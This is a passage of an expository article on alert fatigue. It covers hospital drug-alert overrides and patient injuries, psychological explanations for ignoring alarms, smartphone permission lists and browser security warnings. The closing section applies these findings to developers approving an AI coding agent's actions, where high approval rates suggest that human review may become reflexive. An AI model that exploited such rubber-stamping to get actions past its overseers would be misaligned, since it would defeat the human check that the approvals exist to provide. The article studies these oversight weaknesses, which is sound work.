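Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, and reviewers found 56 injuries. The injury rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides, about six times the rate of 2.74 per 100 after appropriate ones. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite another study with a smaller difference, 9.4% versus 4.3%.

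Reviewers classed 52 of the 56 Boston injuries as possible, meaning that something other than the drug could have caused them, and only four as definite. Of the 50 events classed as serious, 36 were a lengthening of the QTc interval, a change in the heart's electrical trace that signals a higher risk of a fatal rhythm but is not an injury in the everyday sense.

The QTc results also make the sixfold difference hard to interpret. The pharmacists considered the patient's pretreatment QTc when they judged an override, and the researchers counted a later QTc above 500 milliseconds as an injury. A patient who started with a long QTc was more likely both to have an override judged wrong and to cross that limit later, so the method produces part of the link between wrong overrides and injuries.

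A prescriber overrode an alert about combining trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with an HIV drug in a patient whose QTc was already 535 milliseconds on admission. The patient, who was also receiving an antipsychotic, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Reviewers thought the override might have contributed.

If both rates refer to overrides after which the patient received the drug, roughly 43 of the 56 injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate. Those overrides had a lower injury rate but were far more common. A doctor can be right to override an alert and the patient can still be harmed. Preventing every inappropriate override would not have prevented those 43 injuries.

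Other injury counts vary widely. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes a review of more than 47,000 overrides that found seven injuries in its sample. The study of 16,000 interaction alerts found 5.1 injuries per 100 overrides. These figures don't measure how many injuries the alerts could have prevented, because that would require comparing these patients with similar patients whose doctors followed the alert.

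### The 39-fold antibiotic overdose

Wachter reconstructed the overdose at his hospital, UCSF, in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The patient, Pablo Garcia, was a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease who came in for a routine colonoscopy in July 2013. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that Garcia was supposed to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening.

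The doctor entered 160, meaning milligrams, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied the number by the boy's weight, so an order for one tablet became an order for 38½. UCSF had decided not to block doses far above the published maximum, because it treated many rare-disease and research patients who might need unusual doses. An alert was therefore the only safeguard, and the doctor dismissed it. According to PSNet, colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".

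The order then went to Benjamin Chan, the pharmacist who had to approve every drug order for children that afternoon, and he dismissed an alert too. Wachter says UCSF's pharmacists received 160,000 alerts a month and its doctors 30,000. A passage from his work quoted in *The Overdose* (2015) gives a total of 17,000 for doctors, but still far more for pharmacists, with alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 monthly orders.

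Brooke Levitt, the nurse who received the pills, thought the dose was large. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research program. She scanned the barcode, which matched the order, and gave him the pills. A barcode scan only checks that the drug and dose match the doctor's order, so it can't detect that the doctor ordered the wrong dose.

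Shortly after midnight, Garcia complained of numbness and tingling. He later had a grand mal seizure but recovered, according to *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* in The Doctor Weighs In.

Alert fatigue plausibly explains both dismissals, but they may have had different causes. The pharmacist had personally seen an enormous number of alerts. The doctor had been told to ignore them, so she may have been following local custom rather than experiencing fatigue. Fatigue does not explain the nurse's decision, because no alert warned her. The Hospitalist attributes the whole sequence to trust in the computer, which led people to keep the dose at each step.

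### Do alerts improve prescribing anyway?

An overdose after two dismissed alerts draws more attention than a dose that a doctor corrected after seeing an alert, so researchers have to compare prescribing with and without alerts to detect the benefit. A 2025 review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, collected 69 such studies and found that 58 (84%) reported better prescribing.

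High override rates are consistent with this result. If doctors override 90% of alerts, they still change or cancel about one in ten of the orders that trigger them. On the Boston wards, prescribers accepted about 2,800 alerts in ten months. Some of those changes will have been unnecessary.

The benefit was less consistent in the stronger studies. Eight of 13 randomized trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of 56 studies with weaker designs, mostly comparisons of prescribing before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Only two of the trials properly concealed which group the next participants would join. The review also counted how many studies found a benefit without measuring its size. Studies that find no benefit are also less likely to be published.

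Results also depended on the type of alert. Where the review could separate the types, prescribing improved in all 4 studies of allergy alerts, 6 of 7 on dose limits and 9 of 11 on alerts that used laboratory results, but only 5 of 10 on interaction alerts. Researchers have studied overrides most for interaction alerts, so the override literature may make prescribing alerts as a whole look less useful than they are.

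Better prescribing does not always improve patients' health. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter stay in intensive care. In one trial, an alert that was almost impossible to override delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

The evidence that interaction alerts benefit patients is even weaker. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. The odds that clinicians changed their prescribing were about twice as high with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from almost no effect to a fourfold increase. The odds of the harmful interactions the alerts were meant to prevent were 14% lower, with an interval from 44% lower to 34% higher.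 After more than three decades of research, it is still unclear whether interaction alerts prevent a substantial share of these injuries or none.

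## Why do people stop responding to alarms and alerts?

Override rates and response times show how often people fail to act on a prompt, but not why. There are four main explanations, and they call for different remedies.

*Overload* means someone has too much to do, or too many prompts at once, to consider each prompt properly. *Habituation* is a weakening of response caused by repetition alone, so it can happen even when the prompt is useful. In *reasonable discounting*, people learn that a signal is usually wrong or unimportant and give it less weight. The *rare-target effect* is the tendency to miss things that seldom appear, even when looking for them.

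All four can operate at once, but each makes its own prediction.

| Explanation | When people should respond least | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | When they are busy, or several prompts arrive together | How long the prompt has been in use |
| Habituation | After seeing the same prompt many times | Whether the prompt is usually right |
| Reasonable discounting | When the prompt has usually been wrong or unimportant | The number of prompts, if the share of useful ones stays the same |
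| Rare-target effect | When real dangers are a tiny share of the cases checked | The number of prompts, if dangers stay equally rare |

### Is there too much work, or too many prompts?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested overload and habituation as explanations in the same group of clinicians. They analyzed the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record and suggested care such as a flu vaccine or a diabetes test. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts, so most of the useful results concern reminders.

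Clinicians with more visits a year accepted about the same share of reminders as those with fewer. This is evidence against the simplest overload explanation, but yearly visits are a rough measure of workload, since a part-time clinician can have few visits a year and still have very busy days. The study also compared clinicians with one another, so it could not detect whether the same clinician ignores more reminders at busy times.

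For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given one. This may reflect a limit on how much extra care fits into one appointment, rather than clinicians becoming overloaded and reading reminders less carefully. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 21% of them acts on 0.63 per visit. With four reminders, the 30% drop implies an acceptance rate of 14.7%, or 0.59 per visit, which is almost the same amount.

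Other results also count against workload as an explanation. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, though they suspect that this reflects an unmeasured difference between patients. PSNet's *The effect of provider characteristics* summarizes a study in which physicians with fewer patient encounters were more likely to ignore drug alerts.

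Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found high override rates among physicians who saw few alerts. Over four days, 461 physicians in a teaching hospital system entered 18,354 drug orders and saw 2,455 alerts, an average of 1.3 alerts each per day. They overrode 95.1% of the interaction alerts and 90.9% of the allergy alerts. Physicians who saw more alerts did not override a significantly larger share of them (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41). The researchers concluded that alert fatigue does not seem to contribute to the high override rates.

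The study shows that doctors can override nearly all alerts even in a week when they see few of them. It is weaker evidence that the number of alerts makes no difference, because each physician saw only about five during the study and override rates varied little. The statistics are also odd, since an R² of 0.03 across 461 physicians would be highly significant, while a p-value of 0.41 would fit about 25 data points. The analysis may have grouped physicians by how many alerts they saw. Four days of data also could not reveal habits that the doctors had formed over years of using the software.

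A hospital can test overload more directly by removing alerts. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The researchers then looked at orders that triggered only one alert, to be sure which alert the clinician was answering.

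| Alert type | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

After the cut in alerts, acceptance clearly rose only for interaction alerts. If clinicians had been overloaded, it should have risen for every type, as the hospital had hoped. Even the rise for interaction alerts may not reflect a change in behavior, because the remaining ones were all severe and clinicians may have been accepting 3.9% of those all along. But one order in six still triggered an alert, so a deeper cut might have had a different effect.

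The evidence for overload comes mostly from studies of people who receive many messages close together. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. They also cite a review of patient records in which only the number of noncritical alerts appearing at the same time predicted inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts. The second result matters more for safety because it concerns overrides that experts judged wrong.

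### Do responses fade with repetition?

If habituation makes people stop responding, they should respond most to a new prompt and less over time. Ancker and colleagues tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted six new reminders each month, following each reminder for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccines in patients over 65. That fall may have another explanation, because patients who come in late in the flu season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

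Six reminders are a small sample, and none was entirely new to the clinicians. The median clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year from the same software. If people habituate to the look of a pop-up rather than its content, the response to a new reminder could be low from its first day.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that physicians responded to a smaller share of alerts over time. They randomly assigned 178 physicians to receive alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial, and recorded the responses for 36 weeks. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, physicians responded to about 50% of the alerts at first. The rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks and was still 35% in the final week. It declined more steeply among physicians in community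 practices than among those at universities.

The result shows that responses to a repeated alert do not always hold steady, but also that they do not collapse rapidly, at least for this kind of alert. It does not establish habituation as the cause, because the rate at which physicians referred patients to the trial fell much faster than the response rate, from about 33% to 9%. If both rates are shares of the same alerts, about two-thirds of responses led to a referral at the start and about a quarter at the end. Physicians who had become used to the alert would respond less often, but there is no obvious reason why a smaller share of their responses would lead to referrals. They may have been running out of suitable patients, or have learned that the alert seldom led to a suitable patient.

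A better test would change how an alert looks without changing what it reports. People who had habituated to the alert should start responding again, but people who had learned that it is usually wrong would have no reason to. Brain imaging and field studies of computer security warnings provide more direct evidence of habituation than these hospital records. On hospital wards, the evidence over short periods is weak, because Bonafide's larger video study found that recent non-actionable alarms had no effect on nurses' response times.

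### Do people learn which signals to ignore?

In Ancker's study, about a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts were repeats that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians with a higher share of repeats accepted fewer reminders, with acceptance dropping by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in that share.

Ancker and colleagues count this as evidence of overload, since dismissing a repeat takes effort. Discounting explains it at least as well, because a repeat seldom contains new information. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it overrode only 51.9%. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Repetition alone would not produce such a gap. Many clinicians seem to have made a decision about the patient and kept to it, although some of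 the gap must come from differences between the reminders.

*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. If a patient has taken two drugs together without trouble, the clinician has a reason to continue them, although some interactions take a long time to cause harm.

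The laboratory evidence comes from experiments that control how often an alarm is true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. If 75% of alarms were true, they would respond to about 75%. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

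Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is sensible in that it tracks the quality of the signal, but it is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, someone who responds to three-quarters of alarms at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75% for someone who always responds. The person who matches also ignores a quarter of the real emergencies. When only 10% of alarms are true, matching means ignoring nine out of ten emergencies, yet responding every time would still be better if a missed emergency did more than nine times as much harm as a needless check.

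People don't seem to match because they have calculated that it is the best strategy. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports experiments with money at stake in which participants matched even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Many of them agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once someone described it to them. Those who matched also scored lower on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. So although it is reasonable to discount an unreliable alarm, people may not discount it by a reasonable amount.

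Doctors and nurses can often do better than chance at judging which alerts matter, because they have information about the patient that the software lacks. The physicians in Bryant's study accepted 4.9% of interaction alerts, which may be roughly the right share, since few alerts are clinically relevant. But they may not have accepted the right ones, since clinicians at another hospital wrongly overrode some high-priority alerts.

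People may stop responding because useful and useless alerts look the same. At Bayview, alerts for a severe interaction and a duplicate order appeared in the same window, font and color. A doctor who has learned to distrust the window will distrust everything in it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one doctor said that the hospital's alerts were not effective and nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Someone who has given up on alerts is no longer worn down by them, but will also miss the ones that matter.

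### Obeying an alarm and trusting its silence

An alarm system also provides information when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is taking no precautions while it is silent. A nurse complies by going to the bedside when the monitor sounds, and relies on the monitor by attending to another patient because it is quiet.

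In principle, compliance and reliance should depend on different errors. Compliance should fall when there are many false alarms, because they lower the positive predictive value. Reliance should fall when the system misses dangers, because misses lower the *negative predictive value*, the share of silent periods that are safe. A person who knows that an alarm often sounds for no reason but never misses a crisis should be slow to answer it and completely relaxed when it is quiet.

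Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded falsely 32 times. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance what kind of error to expect.

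False alarms slowed responses. Students with many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They were even slower than the students with no alarm, who took 0.91 seconds. Misses did not slow responses, and students whose alarm missed most failures still responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded.

The false-alarm group's alarm caught every failure, so these students had no reason to look at the gauge until it sounded. Surprisingly, while it was silent, they did worse on the joystick task than students with no alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge anyway. False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance.

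These students didn't follow the simple matching pattern. Only 56% of their alarms were true, yet they accepted 93% of the true ones and 35% of the false ones, because they could check the gauge before answering. When people can check, distrust may slow their responses rather than make them miss real alarms. That delay is acceptable if a patient can wait for a second look, and checking helps explain how nurses can ignore most alarms and still reach most emergencies quickly. But the experiment was far from hospital conditions, with only eight students per group and a failure in every second trial.

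Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, repeated the test with a warning system that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". In one comparison, the green cue was right 90% of the time for everyone, but the red cue was right 75% of the time for some students and 95% for others. Students with the less accurate red cue showed no sign of relying on the green one. In the other comparison, the accuracy of the green cue had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red one.

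The researchers had made both kinds of error equally visible, so the students were not just failing to notice misses. The students may have feared missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, and so stopped trusting the green cue as soon as the system seemed unreliable. Similarly, a nurse on a ward might hear so many false alarms that she keeps checking a quiet monitor when she could be with another patient. Manufacturers who accept false alarms to avoid misses may therefore lose some of the benefit they expected from a silent monitor.

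### Why do people miss rare dangers?

Even someone who checks every prompt may miss the one that matters. People searching for a target on a screen, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss it far more often when it rarely appears. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, drew wide attention to this problem. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the share of targets missed can rise from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes.

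Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which targets appeared about half the time and searches in which they appeared 1–30% of the time. The difference in frequency changed how much evidence people wanted before they said "target". The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), which is very large. People's ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not reliably change. Training did not seem to protect against the shift, which was about as large in radiologists and security officers as in novices.

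The true effect may be somewhat smaller than reported. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favor striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that nothing was there. Doctors and baggage screeners seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for them.

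Most experiments use targets that appear 2–5% of the time, but many real dangers are rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of trials from a game in which players searched for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

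Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets during a search. People may stop looking too soon, reject a target they have looked at, or sometimes answer "no target" by mistake because they have got into the rhythm of doing so. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. If this is right, the rare-target effect is closer to the everyday idea of fatigue than the other research suggests.

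Unlike these tasks, an alarm shows the person where to look. The effect is more relevant to the next step, when the person has to judge whether this prompt, unlike the last few hundred, is about a real problem. Pharmacists approving drug orders and users approving an AI agent's commands both make this judgment. The effect may not be the same size for them, because reading an order or a command is different from searching an image.

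### Which remedies fit which cause?

Showing fewer prompts should help against overload, particularly when several would otherwise appear at once. The best ones to remove are repeats for the same patient, which Ancker and colleagues also recommend cutting. When one children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. But the remaining alerts were both fewer and more relevant, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

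Discounting depends less on the number of prompts than on the share that are correct. If a nurse's response rate matched the share of alarms that were true, removing half of the hospital's alarms at random would give her no reason to change it. Removing false alarms until the share of true ones rose from 10% to 50% would make her five times as likely to respond to a real emergency. But people who already dismiss a window without reading it won't notice that its alerts have become more reliable, so better alerts may need to look different from the old ones.

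Varying how a prompt looks should help reduce habituation. It would do little for doctors who have correctly learned that an alert is usually irrelevant, and might take up more of their time. It could also teach them to distrust the new designs.

Rare dangers remain hard to spot even with few prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is about a real danger and a designer removes 900 of the harmless ones, the danger still appears in only 1% of those left. Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including delaying the response, splitting the image in two, and using an eye tracker to show people the areas they had not yet looked at. The evidence on having two people search is mixed.

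Planting known targets among the real cases does work. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of 250 trials. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered through the task or grouped in the middle, and false alarms did not increase. A similar method did raise false alarms in an earlier study by Wolfe's team, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The benefit is also narrow, because when Becker's students looked for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter helped them mainly with that letter. A hospital or software company using this method would therefore need to know roughly what the rare danger will look like.

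## Do people read security warnings and permission requests?

Phones and web browsers show safety prompts to people who, unlike nurses watching a heart monitor, have no training in the dangers involved. Someone installing a coupon app, for example, just wants the coupons. These prompts also work like approval requests, since the software waits for the user to decide.

In 2011, anyone installing an Android app saw a final page listing the *permissions* it requested, such as access to text messages or location. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online, and 17.5% said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app. The researchers also watched people install apps on their own phones. Of 24 people, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed.

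Many people would have misunderstood the list if they had read it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents (2.6%) answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. The scoring was strict, since respondents had to tick every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. But people also did poorly on a simpler test. Just after 25 users had read aloud the permissions of an app on their phone, the researchers asked them whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, no better than guessing.

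Some of the confusion came from the page's design. Permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of the respondents, 35% thought the permission let the app make calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

Fatigue only partly explains why people ignore permission lists. Three of the ten people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list. Another participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps asked for it. But the ten people who had never noticed the list could not have grown tired of reading it. Two of them had mistaken the page for legal terms.

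### Do people accept anything that looks like a license agreement?

Most software users have accepted many license agreements without reading them. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested whether this habit carries over to other requests. They showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a license agreement, the more readily users accepted it without thinking. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, lowered the acceptance rate.

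The researchers judged how carefully people had decided by how long they took and whether they opened the online help. They concluded that users had become habituated to dialogs that offer no real choice. Users may also have accepted deliberately, having learned that refusing a license means not getting the software. Either way, people can neglect a prompt the first time they see it because it looks like older ones. The participants were users of a privacy tool, so they presumably cared more than most people about what they agreed to.

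People sometimes accept a request without wanting to. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) describes a classroom experiment on cookie dialogs, which ask whether a website may store data for purposes such as advertising. Participants who saw a default button for accepting all purposes agreed to more of them than the control group, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often.

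### How quickly does attention fade?

Researchers at Brigham Young University used brain scans to measure habituation to security warnings. In their first study, activity in the brain's visual processing centers fell dramatically the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that, according to a summary quoted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015).

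Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the decline for longer. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were *polymorphic*, meaning their appearance changed each time, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

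Both brain activity and eye movements showed less attention with each repetition. Attention recovered somewhat overnight but still declined over the week, though more slowly for the polymorphic warnings. Participants also saw new images throughout, so the researchers could separate habituation from general tiredness.

Paying less attention to a familiar warning may do no harm, because someone who recognizes it may already know the right response. The same team therefore ran a field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked three apps from an online store each weekday for three weeks. The store listed each app's permissions before installation. The researchers had told students to reject any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. Students saw about five lists a day, and more than a third included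 a forbidden permission.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. Varying the design therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it was equally true of both groups. Reasonably discounting the warnings could explain why both groups became less careful, but not why the group with the fixed design declined so much further.

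The benefit is less certain to last. The study used 16 designs over three weeks, and someone who saw them for years might get used to all of them. The students also knew exactly which four permissions to look for. Changing the design can get people to look at a warning but can't help them understand it.

According to a summary by Vance and colleagues, Cristian Bravo-Lillo's team showed online workers the same dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its text to see whether they would notice. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a second study, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third of what it had been.

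Bravo-Lillo's team also tried making installation dialogs harder to dismiss. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues report in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) that small hurdles improved people's decisions about what to install. They suggest that an extra step helps partly because it makes people look at the warning for longer.

### Why do some browser warnings stop most people?

Outside the laboratory, many people do heed warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome. Malware warnings appear before sites that may install harmful software, and phishing warnings appear before sites that try to trick people into giving away passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has reached the real site over a secure connection.

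| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users ignored most warnings in only one of the six cases. Users had ignored warnings much more often in earlier laboratory studies, partly because those studies tested older designs. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

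The accuracy of the warnings explains some of the pattern. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, while certificate warnings often came from badly configured websites. People who had learned which warnings to trust would behave in roughly this way. But accuracy doesn't explain why Chrome users were twice as likely as Firefox users to click through a certificate warning.

Part of that gap comes from what the browsers counted. By default, Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite it. The same behavior gives a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely when their certificates failed, so its figures left out cases in which users might have been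 most careful. This omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

Repeated warnings may also have made Chrome users less attentive. Users clicked through Chrome's most common certificate error most often, 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates. They also clicked through it faster. This is consistent with fatigue, but expired certificates may also have surprised users more, since they often appear on sites that worked before. *A Week to Remember* (2016), a later study of how long browsers should remember a user's decision, argues that repeating a warning the user believes is false undermines trust without improving security.

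The number of clicks seems to matter less than designers expected. Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more often than Firefox users did, and Chrome required one click where Firefox required three. But Chrome users also clicked through malware and phishing warnings more often, even though those took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as many times as necessary. Later estimates put the benefit of extra steps at 2–15%, depending on how complicated the steps are.

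Visual design had a larger effect. Firefox's certificate warning showed a picture of a policeman and had "untrusted" in its title. In a later experiment, design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers.

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. The new version replaced technical terms with the title "Your connection is not private", made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". Users heeded 62% of the new warnings, up from 37% of the old ones. Yet Felt and colleagues found that people understood the new text little better than the old. They heeded the new warning more often mainly because the safe choice was easier to see and take.

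A design that pushes people toward one answer works well when the safe choice is obvious and has little downside, such as leaving a suspicious website. If either choice could be right, the design will sometimes push people toward a mistake.

### When is it rational to ignore a warning?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people often have good reason to reject security advice. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009), he proposed that following a piece of advice is worthwhile only if

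cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Following security advice usually takes time for everyone who does it, but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Phishing, for example, caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours sorting it out, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much time as it could save. At twice the US minimum wage, that time would cost American users $15.9 billion a year, while Herley put direct phishing losses at $60 million, most of which banks covered.

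He was even more critical of certificate warnings. He knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and phishing sites rarely triggered them because most did not use certificates. He concluded that virtually every certificate warning was a false alarm.

The calculation is a strong objection to advice that people must follow all the time, but a weaker one to a warning that appears only when danger is likely. In Akhawe and Felt's data, about half of the Chrome users who heeded a certificate warning left within 3.5 seconds. If a mistake wastes ten hours, spending 3.5 seconds on each warning saves time overall as long as it prevents more than one such mistake in about every 10,000 warnings. Malware and phishing warnings easily met that standard, because they were nearly always right.

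The result also depends on the size of the loss. If a phishing victim lost a working year of 2,000 hours instead of ten, the average loss would rise to 444 minutes per user, and a minute of checking a day would be worthwhile if it prevented every attack. Some people have far more to lose. Felt and colleagues describe certificate warnings that appeared during apparent attacks on Facebook users in Syria and on Google and GitHub users in China, and write that ignoring such a warning can lead to imprisonment for some users. An average over all users doesn't show these cases, and a browser usually can't identify the users in danger.

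Herley's argument is also weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A user whose bank refunds stolen money has little reason to be careful, but the bank still loses the money. Herley accounts for this by comparing the total cost of the advice with the combined losses of users and banks, and for phishing the advice still costs more. The result could be different for an employee who ignores a warning to save a few seconds and exposes thousands of customers' records, since the customers would bear most of the harm.

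The number of victims may also be low partly because people heed warnings. Most users in the 2013 data turned back from malware and phishing sites, and more of them would presumably have become victims if they had continued. Judging warnings by the remaining harm therefore underestimates how much they help.

Even when ignoring a warning is rational, people may ignore it for other reasons. The students in the app store experiment were much more careful when the warning's appearance kept changing, even though a jiggle or a red background doesn't change how much harm a mistake would do.

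## Do people start to rubber-stamp an AI agent's approval requests?

A developer starts a coding agent in a project folder and describes a task, such as fixing a failing test. The agent reads the test, edits a source file, runs the test again, perhaps installs a missing package, and repeats this cycle until it finishes or the developer stops it. A long session can take hundreds of steps. The software may pause to ask for approval before any step that could change something. The developer can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and turn off future requests for commands of that kind.

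The number of requests depends on the product as well as the task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool's standard settings required approval before every file write and shell command. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that three, including Codex, edited files in the project folder without asking. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, but the company's figures on how users answer requests predate that change.

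### What can a 93% approval rate show?

The most quoted figure is that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests. Anthropic published it when explaining how it built the automated reviewer, and updated it to 97% in August 2026. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

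If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a careless one approves 100%. Rejections over ordinary disagreements about how to do the task would hide that difference.

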